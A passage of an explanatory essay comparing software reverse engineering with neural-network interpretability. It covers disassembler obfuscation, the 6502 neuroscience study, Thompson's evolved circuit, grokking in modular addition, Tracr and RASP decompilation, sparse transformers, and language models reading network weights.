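*Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* reports a conversation between Neel Nanda, who studies neural networks, and Itay Yona, an expert in reverse engineering software and hardware. Nanda had assumed that reverse engineers try to turn the whole binary back into source code. Yona explained that this is rarely the goal. Beginners get lost in the details, while experts make educated guesses and look for just enough evidence to choose between them. Experts try to think as the programmer would have, in terms of C rather than individual instructions.

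Yona gave the example of a program that handles images. Such a program often has to decompress them, which takes a lot of multiplication with fractional numbers. This arithmetic is rare in most other parts of a program. If the code that loads images calls a block that does a lot of it, that block probably does the decompression.

Yona also named a major difference between programs and networks. A reverse engineer mostly needs to know how a program represents its inputs, which is usually easy to find out because programs use standard formats. A program that handles images, for instance, has to store their height and width somewhere. In a network, the representations are very hard to find. Olah called finding them arguably the central task of interpretability, so much of Yona's advice applies only after researchers have done it. The advice to think like the programmer is also hard to follow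 because a network has no programmer. Nanda hoped that general principles of how networks learn might serve instead, but was unsure whether the comparison held.

Nanda took from the conversation the idea that researchers could train a small network to do one task, work out in detail how it does so, and then look for the same patterns in a large network. Nanda described a match as evidence but not proof. The MIT team's mistake shows why, because they recognised a familiar routine and were right about what it computed but wrong about how it worked.

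In an online discussion of the notes, a researcher who had spent three years on automated reverse engineering objected that Yona had left out the tools. Programs such as IDA Pro and Ghidra first analyse a binary automatically, which can take hours if the binary is large. The researcher argued that people can concentrate on the interesting parts only because decades of engineering have automated the rest. Yona was not convinced that this had required decades of tool development, since computer scientists had described programs as graphs from the beginning. The researcher replied that good tools still save even experts a lot of time.

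The MIT team worked out the Morris worm with a disassembler and a manual, which seems to support Yona. But the worm came to only a few thousand lines of C, and several experts shared the work. Yona told Nanda that program files range from a few megabytes to hundreds of megabytes. In the largest, a reader needs tools even to find the few functions worth reading.

Another commenter thought Yona's advice could mislead beginners, because experts can safely skip details only after spending a long time learning them. Yona agreed, and said that most people he knew in the field already had this knowledge and needed to learn how to use it.

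### Programs designed to resist their readers

Some programmers try to make their code hard to understand, to protect trade secrets or to hide what malware does. This is called obfuscation. The worm's disguised text is a simple example. Ts'o undid the disguise in an evening, although Spafford thought the worm's author must have used a special program or a modified compiler to add it, which would have taken considerable effort.

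Other methods are aimed at disassemblers. The last instructions of the shop's function are 83 C0 05, which adds 5, and C3, which returns to the caller. A programmer could put three bytes in front of them:

EB 01 **B8** 83 C0 05 C3

EB 01 makes the processor skip the next byte, B8, so the function still adds 5 and returns. But B8 is the first byte of a five-byte instruction that puts a number into eax. A linear sweep doesn't follow the jump, so it decodes B8 83 C0 05 C3 as that one instruction, and both the addition and the return disappear from the listing.

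Recursive descent follows the jump and decodes the instructions correctly. The programmer can mislead it too by replacing the jump with a conditional one whose condition is always true, for example that n × (n + 1) is even. A disassembler that doesn't detect that the condition is always true will treat the B8 as a possible next instruction, and will have to choose between two readings of the same bytes. A person may spot one such trick immediately, but thousands of different ones take much longer.

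Malware authors often go further and pack their programs. A packed binary contains the real program, compressed or encrypted, and a short piece of code that restores it in memory when it runs. Until then, a disassembler shows only that short piece of code, and the lists of text and system functions that most of Votipka's participants started with are of little use. The malware analysts in the study unpacked such programs first and then worked as usual. Some malware also checks whether it is running in a debugger. One participant changed the program so that this check always returned "no".

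The accuracy figures for disassemblers don't apply to programs like these. Wijayadi and colleagues left malware out of their main tests because its writers can make disassembly arbitrarily difficult. They did, however, build programs whose disassembly omitted the instructions for a vulnerability they had inserted, which showed that an attacker can exploit a disassembler's known mistakes.

Yona had no general recipe for obfuscated code, but told Nanda that such code must be possible to understand, because the computer has to be able to run it. This argument is convincing for encrypted code, since the real instructions have to appear in memory at some point. It is less convincing for code padded with pointless instructions, because a person has to work out which instructions matter, while the processor can just run them all.

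## A designed chip studied like a brain, and a circuit that nobody designed

The people who took the Morris worm apart could look up what every instruction did, and they knew what programs written in C usually look like. Neuroscientists have no such manual for the brain, and no known right answers to check their methods against. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried those methods on the MOS 6502 processor, which engineers understand completely. Two decades earlier, Adrian Thompson had made a working circuit that no engineer designed. The two cases help to separate difficulties caused by poor tools from those caused by a lack of design.

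### Neuroscience on a known processor

The 6502 dates from 1975 and powered the Commodore 64 home computer, and an almost identical chip ran Atari's game console. A group called Visual6502 removed the casing of several 6502s with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how the chip's 3,510 transistors connect. A transistor is a tiny switch that a voltage turns on or off. The group's simulation computes the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, accurately enough to run original games.

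Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on this simulation and treated each game as a behaviour of the chip. They recorded ten seconds of each, with nobody playing.

The researchers knew what a good explanation would look like. The 6502 fetches, decodes and executes one instruction after another. For an addition, the decoder switches on the arithmetic unit. This unit contains one-bit adders, each adder consists of a few logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Electrical engineering students learn this hierarchy, so a method that works should recover at least some of it.

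### Removing transistors one at a time

Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording damaged each transistor in turn by forcing it permanently on, and checked whether each game still got as far as drawing its first picture:

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

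(The published figures add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

Disabling any one of 186 transistors stopped only a single game, but these transistors belong to simple parts such as adders, which do the same job in every game. Jonas and Kording therefore called the apparent specialisation of some of them in Donkey Kong "grossly misleading".

A simplified example shows how the mistake can arise. An adder carries a 1 when both of its input bits are 1. Suppose damage to one transistor breaks only this carry. If Donkey Kong adds two such bits while it starts up and the other games don't, the damage will stop only Donkey Kong. But a fourth game might use the same carry, and Pitfall might use it a minute later. For the same reason, some of the 1,565 apparently harmless transistors may be essential once a game is under way.

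The design also shows that the search for a Donkey Kong transistor could not have succeeded. The three games run on the same processor wiring and differ in their programs, which are stored outside the processor.

### Recording the transistors at work

Neuroscientists also record when single nerve cells fire, and draw tuning curves, which show how a cell's firing rate changes with what the animal sees or does. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched on as a firing, and compared every transistor's firing rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors seemed tuned to particular brightnesses. But Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that none of the five examples they published was directly involved in setting the brightness. The apparent tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game.

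They then looked for correlations. Most pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated, but in a sample of 64, the combinations that fired together were very different from what independent transistors would produce. Recordings from brains show the same pattern, and neuroscientists often take it as a clue to how cells interact. It is a weak clue, because the pattern also appears in a chip whose parts interact very simply.

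Activity averaged over whole regions of the chip had rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but the rhythms were only by-products of the computation. Jonas and Kording also used these averages to test for Granger causality, that is, whether one region's past activity improves predictions of another's. The test correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator. But it also wrongly linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the other registers.

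The most ambitious method, dimensionality reduction, used all 3,510 transistors at once. It looks for a small number of underlying signals that together reproduce most of the activity. Jonas and Kording chose six because that number gave the most interpretable results, then compared them with 25 signals they knew from the design. Two of the six followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These signals exist in the chip, but finding them doesn't explain how it decodes an instruction or adds two numbers.

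Jonas and Kording had earlier presented a similar result as a success. In *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), they used an algorithm to sort the transistors around three of the 6502's registers by their connections. They considered the sorting successful because computer architects would recognise the resulting types, such as one containing transistors that store data. In 2017 they described the same analysis as only "superficially impressive". The groups were real, but they did not bring anyone near to understanding how the processor works.

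Many of the other findings also describe the data accurately, but they are shallow because no reader could work out the cycle of fetching, decoding and executing from them. Even the simulation, which reproduces everything the chip does, doesn't explain how it works. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), written partly in response to the study, proposes a definition of reverse engineering that excludes such copies. It requires a description that is much shorter than the system and lets people change the system's behaviour by altering as little of it as possible.

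### Was the test fair?

According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, when Jonas presented the work at an MIT workshop, some people said they'd had the same idea years before, and others accused him of attacking a straw man. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called comparing brains with processors "provocative, but misleading". Brains are partly random and have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones. Sejnowski also argued that in a brain the software is the hardware, unlike in a processor, where they are separate.

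Randomness and spare circuits should make a brain harder to analyse than a chip, so they are a weak defence of the methods. The point about software is more serious, because it explains why removing transistors could not reveal anything specific to a game. It also limits what the study implies about neural networks. In Olah's comparison, the processor corresponds to a network's architecture and the program to its weights. Removing a neuron also removes its weights, which are part of the "program", so it may reveal more than removing a transistor does.

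*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, a neuroscientist's blog post, offers a guess about why neuroscientists' methods find more in language models than in a processor. Engineers design each layer of a computer so that people working on one layer can ignore the others, and a transistor's activity therefore has little to do with what appears on the screen. Training adjusts all of a network's weights according to the errors in its output, which the post suggests ties the network's parts more closely to the things it deals with. The author still doubts that these methods will ever explain a language model as precisely as engineers can explain a chip.

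Other critics objected to the choice of behaviours. Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, argued that ten seconds of a game without a player is not behaviour. They thought even a complete recording of a real game would be useless to someone with no hypothesis about the task. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study how the figures move, how the score changes and what the joystick does, and only then ask how the chip produces them.

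Jonas and Kording accepted part of this criticism in advance. Their simulation ran only 1,000 clock cycles a second, far too slow for anyone to play the game, and they wrote that the removals would have meant more if they had controlled exactly which code was running. But studying Donkey Kong would mostly help someone understand the game's program. To find an adder in the 6502, a researcher needs to suspect that processors contain adders, and would not get that idea from watching the game.

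A third objection is that removing parts one at a time misleads even when parts do have special roles. Suppose a network scores 10 points as long as either of two neurons is working. Removing one neuron doesn't change the score, so each seems useless, yet removing both lowers the score to 0. A fairer method averages each neuron's effect over every order of removal. In either order, the first removal lowers the score by 0 points and the second by 10, so each neuron's average effect is 5 points. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value.

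Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, tried both methods on a small network that had learned to play Space Invaders, though not very well. When they removed neuron 0 and all its connections, the score hardly changed. But when they cut only the neuron's connection to itself, the score fell further than after any other single cut. Neuron 0 was also the most important neuron by Shapley value, which they estimated from 1,000 random orders.

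Combined removals therefore give a more reliable ranking, but a ranking doesn't show what neuron 0 computes. Fakhar and Hilgetag had to study its interactions with other neurons separately. The computation required also grows quickly with the number of parts. The 6502 has more than six million pairs of transistors and far more groups of three.

### Thompson's evolved circuit

Researchers who look for adders in the 6502 can find them because its designers put them there. In the mid-1990s, at the University of Sussex, Thompson used an automatic search to produce a circuit without specifying its parts. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the experiment, which he first presented at a conference in 1996.

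Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip that turns into a different circuit when someone writes new settings to its memory. The chip had 64 by 64 cells, and he used a 10 by 10 corner. Each cell can combine signals from its four neighbours according to a logical rule, and can also pass signals on. Each cell needs 18 bits of settings, so 1,800 bits describe the whole circuit. The number of possible settings has 542 digits.

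The circuit had to tell apart two tones, of 1,000 and 10,000 cycles per second, by producing a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson did not provide one. Each cell reacts within five billionths of a second, while a single cycle of the faster tone lasts a ten-thousandth of a second. Many people thought the task was impossible. The search went as follows:

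1. A computer generates 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. It loads each string onto the real chip, plays five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measures the average output voltage.
3. It scores each circuit by how much its output differs between the two tones.
4. It copies the best string unchanged into the next generation. It makes the other 49 from strings in the current generation, favouring those with high scores. Usually it combines two strings, and it flips a few bits at random.
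5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with the new generation.

At first, the best circuit produced 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied the input tone to the output. Later circuits produced waveforms that Thompson said would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer", and by about generation 4,100 the output looked perfect. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. Earlier attempts had failed because they scored circuits only on whether the output was above or below a threshold. Like gradient descent, the search needed a measure that reflected small improvements.

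The odd waveforms arose because a logic gate is an amplifier made of transistors. It behaves like a textbook logic gate only if it has time to settle at high or low before its inputs change. Digital designers follow rules that ensure this, but the search did not enforce them, so the cells could also use voltages in between.

### Cells that mattered without a connection

Thompson first traced every path that led to the output to find out which cells the final circuit needed. About half of the cells and wires had no path to the output. He then looked for the largest set of cells he could hold at constant values without harming the circuit. A program picked cells at random, held them constant one by one, and released a cell if the score fell. Some cells had so little effect that the program missed it, though the damage became noticeable once several of them were held constant. Thompson had to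 identify these himself by watching the output on an oscilloscope for minutes at a time.

By Thompson's count, the circuit needed only 32 cells. But some cells with no path to the output also mattered. When he fixed the result of one such cell's logical rule, which no other cell used, the circuit performed much worse. He suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. The 1,800 bits specify every digital connection in the circuit but contain no information about such influences.

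The circuit also depended on temperature. During the search, the temperature had varied over a range of about 10 °C around an average of 31 °C, and the circuit worked throughout that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the boundary between high and low tones shifted and the output for one of the two test tones became unsteady.

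When Thompson moved the circuit to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. A different circuit from the final generation came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new region, and after another 100 generations the search had fully adapted to it. The original circuit also performed worse on a second chip of the same model. *Evolution in Materio* describes a later experiment, loosely based on Thompson's, in which researchers evolved a tone discriminator in another physical material, though not every attempt succeeded.

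### How far the later analysis got

In 1999, Thompson and Paul Layzell published a longer investigation of how the circuit worked. They began by assuming that it was ordinary digital logic and divided it into three parts, A, B and C. If so, A and B would settle into fixed states within 20 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) of the input going high and stay there until the input went low. C, which produces the output, was also inactive then.

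This was puzzling because the circuit responded to how long the input stayed high during each pulse. A pulse lasts 500,000 nanoseconds for the low tone and 50,000 for the high tone, and the correct output appears within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end. Something in the chip therefore had to track the pulse's length while the circuit was apparently doing nothing.

Thompson and Layzell looked for hidden activity. They measured the chip's power consumption, which dropped to its resting level during the pulse. They routed internal signals to an outside pin, although this sometimes stopped the circuit from working, and they used two spare cells to build a detector for very short spikes. None of these tests found any. Neither a simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate chips could tell the tones apart, so the circuit evidently depended on physical details of the original chip.

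The records of the search were more helpful. Thompson and Layzell went back to the first circuit that had responded to frequency. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at a single rate, yet the two circuits had identical logic diagrams. They differed only in details such as the source of an input that a cell did not use.

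With this clue, they could explain most of the final circuit. The length of the pulse changes the state from which A starts to oscillate, and B and C convert the difference into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell reproduced this conversion in a simulation. The conversion depends on tiny delays in the signals from A, and the unconnected cells lie on or beside the path of those signals. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with those cells.

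They never found out how the pulse changes the state of A. Their best guess was that an electrical charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere in the chip. They could still conclude that the circuit is very unlikely to develop a fault of its own after running normally for a long time, because each high pulse resets the logic to the same state.

### What the two cases imply for neural networks

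Thompson and Layzell came much closer to an explanation than Jonas and Kording did, even though they sometimes broke their circuit by measuring it. Jonas and Kording could read every transistor without disturbing the chip. The comparison is a little unfair, because Jonas and Kording were testing standard methods and did not use what they knew about processors. But such knowledge made the difference, because Thompson and Layzell understood electronics well enough to think of possible mechanisms, such as circulating spikes, and devise a test for each. Jonas and Kording wrote that they could have searched for adders if they had known that the chip contained them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) extends this argument to AI, where researchers also lack a theory of which structures do which jobs.

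The evolved circuit also shows why such a theory may be harder to find for a system without a designer. Thompson explained that engineers divide a system into parts and restrict how the parts interact because they could not keep track of it otherwise. His search, like the training of the shop's network, evaluated only the output. Neither process guarantees parts with separate jobs, though Thompson and Layzell did find three parts with partly distinct roles in the circuit.

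The evolved circuit's strangest feature, its use of physical effects outside the rules of digital logic, is much less of a concern for neural networks. People usually run networks as digital arithmetic, on processors whose designers followed the rules that Thompson's search ignored. The same weights give almost the same outputs on another processor or in a warmer room. Small rounding differences remain, and training could in principle come to depend on them. But rounding follows published rules, so researchers can reproduce it exactly if they need to.

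When Thompson and Layzell could not explain part of their circuit, they had good reason to suspect that the cause was something they had not measured. Researchers with full access to a neural network already have every number that determines its output, so if they can't explain what it does, another measurement of the hardware is unlikely to help.

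## Small neural networks that have been read back as algorithms

Researchers can have every number in a network without knowing what the numbers do together. In the clearest successes so far, they trained a small network on a single task, usually one a programmer could solve in a few lines of code, and then worked out which method the network had learned.

### Addition on a circle

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. Clocks use 12, so seven hours after 8 o'clock it is 3 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used 113 as the fixed number. They trained a small transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

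A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each item of its input. Attention heads copy information between the lists, and ordinary neurons, like those in the shop's network, then process each list separately. Finally, the network scores every possible answer and outputs the one with the highest score. This network had four attention heads, 512 neurons and about 226,000 weights. It quickly memorised the sums in its training data, but it got other sums right only after about 10,000 passes through that data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

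Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network turns numbers into angles. A clock face shows how this works for 8 + 7:

1. Each hour is 30° further around the dial, so 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine. These are −0.5 and −0.87 for 240°, and −0.87 and −0.5 for 210°.
2. The network combines them with two formulas from school trigonometry. The cosine of the summed angle is cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b, which gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0. Its sine is sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b, which gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. An angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°.
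3. The network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and 90°. The 3 is at exactly 90°, so it gets the highest possible score, 1.

The neighbouring answers, 2 and 4, score 0.87, which is rather close. With 113 numbers on the dial, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998. The network therefore uses several dials that turn at different speeds, and adds up the scores. On the clock, a second dial could move 150° per hour:

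| Possible answer | Score from the first dial | Score from both dials |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | −1 | −2 |

The correct answer now leads by 1 instead of 0.13. The trained network used five dials, and adding 1 moves them 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps respectively around a circle of 113.

Co-author Tom Lieberum found the first clue when he noticed that values inside the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. Only six of 56 possible frequencies had a sizeable presence in the weights that read in the numbers, and later parts of the network used five of those six. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's output.

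Regular patterns can mislead, as the apparent tuning of the 6502's transistors did. Nanda and colleagues therefore also changed the network and measured its loss on all the sums:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Remove everything from the final scores except the five speeds | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the five speeds from what the neurons contribute to the scores | 5.27 |

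Guessing blindly among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73, so without the five speeds the network did worse than chance. Removing everything except the five speeds from the scores made it slightly better. This is strong evidence that the network depends on the trigonometric method, but the formula accounts for only 95% of the variation in the scores, and nobody has explained what the other 5% does, if anything.

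The explanation also showed why the improvement was delayed. By following the five speeds through training, Nanda and colleagues found that the network built the trigonometric method between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while its test results were still poor. Those results jumped afterwards, when a standard part of training that pushes weights towards zero removed the memorised sums. Nobody could have learned this from the network's answers alone. But the analysis took a lot of manual work, and the researchers thought larger networks would need automated methods.

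Other networks can learn to do the same sums in different ways. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) mentions networks without attention whose algorithms do not use the trigonometric formulas. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports, in its review of earlier work, that changing the training settings alone can produce a qualitatively different mechanism. A researcher who recognises the task a network performs therefore still has to check which algorithm it uses.

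### Tracr, a compiler for transformers

Nanda and colleagues had no independent record of the right explanation, so they could only test their own. Researchers can get such a record by building a network from a program they already know. Pang and colleagues did much the same for disassemblers by compiling their own test programs.

In 2021, Weiss and colleagues proposed RASP, a programming language suited to transformers. Its main operations correspond to things a transformer can do. "Select" determines which input positions each position reads from, "aggregate" averages the values at those positions, and elementwise operations change the value at each position separately. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler by David Lindner and colleagues that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. As *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) explains,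 researchers can then run an interpretability tool on the compiled network and check whether the tool recovers the right mechanism.

Compiled networks also provide training examples for a decompiler. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated a large set of programs with their compiled weights and trained a model to recover each program from its weights. The model reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of the programs it produced behaved the same as the originals.

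These weights are much easier to read than trained ones. Tracr gives each variable in the program its own direction in the activations, so there is no superposition. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes attempts to make compiled networks more realistic. For one set of 86 networks, the makers trained a compressed version of each so that changing a part of it had the same effect as the matching change in the original. A tool that fails on Tracr's networks is probably no good, but one that succeeds may still fail on an ordinary trained network. Lindner and colleagues concede that nobody is ever likely to compile a full language model this way.

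### Decompiling trained transformers into RASP

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, went in the opposite direction, turning transformers they had trained in the ordinary way into programs. They used their own dialect of RASP, called D-RASP. Every program starts with two variables, one for the symbol at each position and one for the position's number.

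The first step is an exact translation. Inside a transformer, each part adds its output to a shared running total, which mixes information about symbols with information about positions. D-RASP separates the two by giving every route through the network its own variable. For example, an attention head compares two positions, each carrying both kinds of information. The translation replaces this comparison with four: symbol with symbol, symbol with position, position with symbol, and position with position. Their sum equals what the head originally computed.

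Most variables in the translation have a readable meaning, such as how often each letter has occurred so far, regardless of how many neurons the network has. But the translation can become very long, because the number of routes multiplies with every layer. It has 56 lines for a network with one layer of four attention heads, and 16,201,616 for a network with four such layers. The longer translation is faithful, but no more readable than a disassembled binary.

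The translation is exact only if the network's answers change little when its layer normalisation is simplified. Transformers usually contain this step, which divides each list of numbers by its own spread. Each list is a sum of parts, so the division makes the effect of one part depend on all the others. Huang and colleagues replaced the varying divisor with a fixed one, and counted the decompilation as a failure if this changed the answers too much.

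The second step, pruning by intervention, gives each connection an adjustable gate. Closing a gate replaces whatever passes through it with the same constant for every input. A training procedure then adjusts the gates. It rewards keeping the output close to the original network's and penalizes each gate left open. The procedure starts with large groups of connections, which avoids having to write out all 16 million lines.

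Finally, the method replaces the remaining tables of numbers, where possible, with ready-made operations such as "the same symbol" or "the previous position". This worked for about a third of the selections and a fifth of the operations neurons carried out. People had to interpret the rest by looking at inputs and outputs.

Huang and colleagues counted a decompilation as successful if the program gave the same answer as the network on at least 90% of randomly chosen inputs. If the answer was a sequence, every item had to match. They say they chose the 90% threshold by common sense. This test is much weaker than the byte-for-byte test in matching decompilation, since a program can pass while giving a different answer from the network on one input in ten.

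### The program for the most frequent letter

One of the tasks was to name the most frequent letter in a string. Both networks that Huang and colleagues decompiled for this task, the one with 56 lines and the one with 16,201,616, shrank to the same three lines. In ordinary words, they are:

```
shares = fraction of the input so far that each symbol makes up
scores = 10,000 × shares for letters, 0 for markers
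answer = probabilities computed from scores
```

If the input is "o b r o" with a marker at each end, there are six symbols, so "o" has a share of 2/6, and "b", "r" and the two markers have 1/6 each. The second line gives "o" a score of 3,333, "b" and "r" 1,667 each, and the markers 0. The third line turns these scores into probabilities, and "o" gets nearly all the probability. Without the special rule for markers, the letter in a one-letter input would tie with both markers.

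The program uses an attention head in the simplest way, to average over the whole string. It doesn't use the neurons or the positions of the letters. Because it works with proportions, it applies to strings of any length.

For the smaller network, the program matched the network's answers on 99% of inputs. It also solved the task almost perfectly, while the network got 98.4% right on the longest strings. The program explains very well how the network gets its answers right, but it doesn't explain the network's mistakes, which might matter most to someone checking a network for safety.

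Some of the other programs are just as short. One sorts a list by repeatedly finding the smallest number that is larger than the current one. Another copies a string that has no repeated symbols by finding where the current symbol appeared earlier and outputting the symbol that followed it. Researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, in language models.

In another task, the network had to predict which symbols could come next in a string of brackets nested at most four deep. The network computes each symbol's share of the string so far, so it can't count the open brackets directly. But the start marker occurs exactly once, so its share can serve as a unit. After four opening brackets, the brackets have a share of 4/5 and the marker has 1/5. The opening brackets' share minus the closing brackets' share is then four times the marker's share, so the network rules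 out another opening bracket.

### When decompilation fails

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested whether they could also handle 51 to 150. Earlier theoretical work had suggested that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP program can solve the task. The results largely fit this idea:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Network generalised to longer inputs | Decompiled |
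|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, such as sorting | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule) | 17 | 14 | 9 |

Decompilation failed for every network on the six tasks where the networks did not generalise. Three of those tasks were algorithmic: copying strings with many repeated symbols, deciding whether the number of 1s is even, and adding binary numbers.

These figures are for the best of many networks the researchers trained for each task. For a counting task, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Only one generalised, and it was the only one they could decompile. For the task of finding the most frequent letter, they could decompile all ten. Pruning left these ten networks with seven different sets of connections, but all ten decompiled to the same program. This is a good sign, because a decompiler should ignore differences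 in where a network carries out a step.

Huang and colleagues think the failures reveal something about the networks. A network that can add only numbers of familiar length has probably learned many rules of thumb, in which case there is no short program to find. To test this, they took six networks that were nearly perfect on short inputs but poor on the longest ones, and required the decompiled program to match the network only on the short inputs. This let them decompile three of the six. The other three apparently use complicated methods even where they give the right answers.

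The five formal languages are harder to explain in this way, because the networks handled long strings perfectly. The researchers could not replace the layer normalisation with a fixed divisor for any of them. One of the five was brackets nested at most three deep, although the method had worked for depths of two, four and twelve. Changing the 4 to a 3 in the program for depth four produces a short program for depth three. The depth-three network must be doing something else, and the method can't show whether that is simple or complicated. For another of the five, theory predicts that no program exists in a closely related programming language.

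Whether a network generalised did not perfectly predict whether it could be decompiled, either. On a task of copying strings without repeated pairs of symbols, all ten networks generalised but only seven could be decompiled. On a task that mixed three majority votes, none of the ten networks generalised by the researchers' standard, yet the researchers decompiled two of them.

Research on modular multiplication shows how the method of analysis can make a network look unreadable. Earlier researchers had looked for the waves that explain addition and found a mix of waves at every possible speed, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they had put the numbers in the wrong order, and the waves appear when each number is represented by an exponent. With a modulus of 7, for example, the first six powers of 3 leave the remainders 3, 2, 6, 4,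 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, the network can treat them as the second and third powers, add 2 and 3, and look up the fifth power, which is 5, the same remainder that 12 leaves. The network thus turns multiplication into addition, which it does on a circle, much as Nanda's network did.

A failed decompilation shows only that one method found no short description of the network in one language. There is stronger evidence that the network has no short description when several methods fail, or when the network itself fails on new inputs.

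Huang and colleagues say in their conference slides that a whole language model probably cannot be translated into a short RASP program, though it may contain short programs for particular jobs. Its training data include grammar and facts about the world, which no short algorithm produces. The exact translation would also be impractically long, so any pruning would have to work without writing it out.

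### Training networks to be easier to read

Researchers can also design networks to be easier to read. In 2023, Friedman and colleagues trained a restricted kind of transformer that can be converted directly into a readable program. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao et al., 2025) describes a less restrictive approach, in which most of a transformer's weights are forced to be zero during training so that each neuron has few connections.

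They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of several simple tasks. In the sparse models, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary dense models that predicted text about equally well. When the researchers disabled a circuit and left the rest of the network intact, the model became much worse at the task. This test matters because a circuit that can do a task on its own might still have a duplicate elsewhere in the network.

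*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether single weights can be explained outside such circuits. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be, far more than in dense models. Weights of zero need no explanation, so these results account for a large part of the network.

Like a program compiled without optimisation, a sparse model is easier to follow but is not the one people use. Gao and colleagues tried to address this by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. A circuit found in the sparse model can help explain the dense one only if the bridges are accurate.

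### Language models as readers of weights

In all of this work, people or purpose-built programs read the networks. On 2 November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that a general-purpose language model, GPT-6 Astra, could read and write the weights of small networks directly. They called this weight-space programming. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) defines the term as working from a description in ordinary language, without gradient descent.

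*Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a replication with Claude, lists many of the original results, obtained with Astra. For each of four networks, Astra received the weights as text and named the game the network had learned to play. Given only the middle layers of three small language models, it correctly identified each one's training text as English, Japanese in Latin letters or Python code. It also repaired a network that drove a simulated car into a ramp, where the car stalled. Astra changed 3.5% of the network's 171,664 weights in a single reply, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs.

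Astra could also write networks. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes one with 20,486 weights that scored 517 on a version of the game Breakout, while a network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of training. Astra wrote it in one reply, without tools or a chance to try out different versions, so it must have known how to express a strategy in weights. But this is closer to what Tracr does than to decompiling, and someone who can write a clear program may still struggle to read one written by someone else.

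Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested only whether Claude Opus 5.5 could read a network's weights. He trained image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each and gave Claude the weights as text, without tools or the names of the classes. When the networks had been trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, Claude named the collection and, in a later test, identified all ten classes.

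Ahmed then reordered the classes in one network's output, which did not affect how well the network worked. Claude correctly identified which outputs belonged to the vehicle group, but still named them according to the usual order. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong. Claude made a similar mistake with a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. It identified a "dark green" feature that favoured the output for trees, but called that output "frog" because it mistook the network for one that had learned CIFAR-10's animals.

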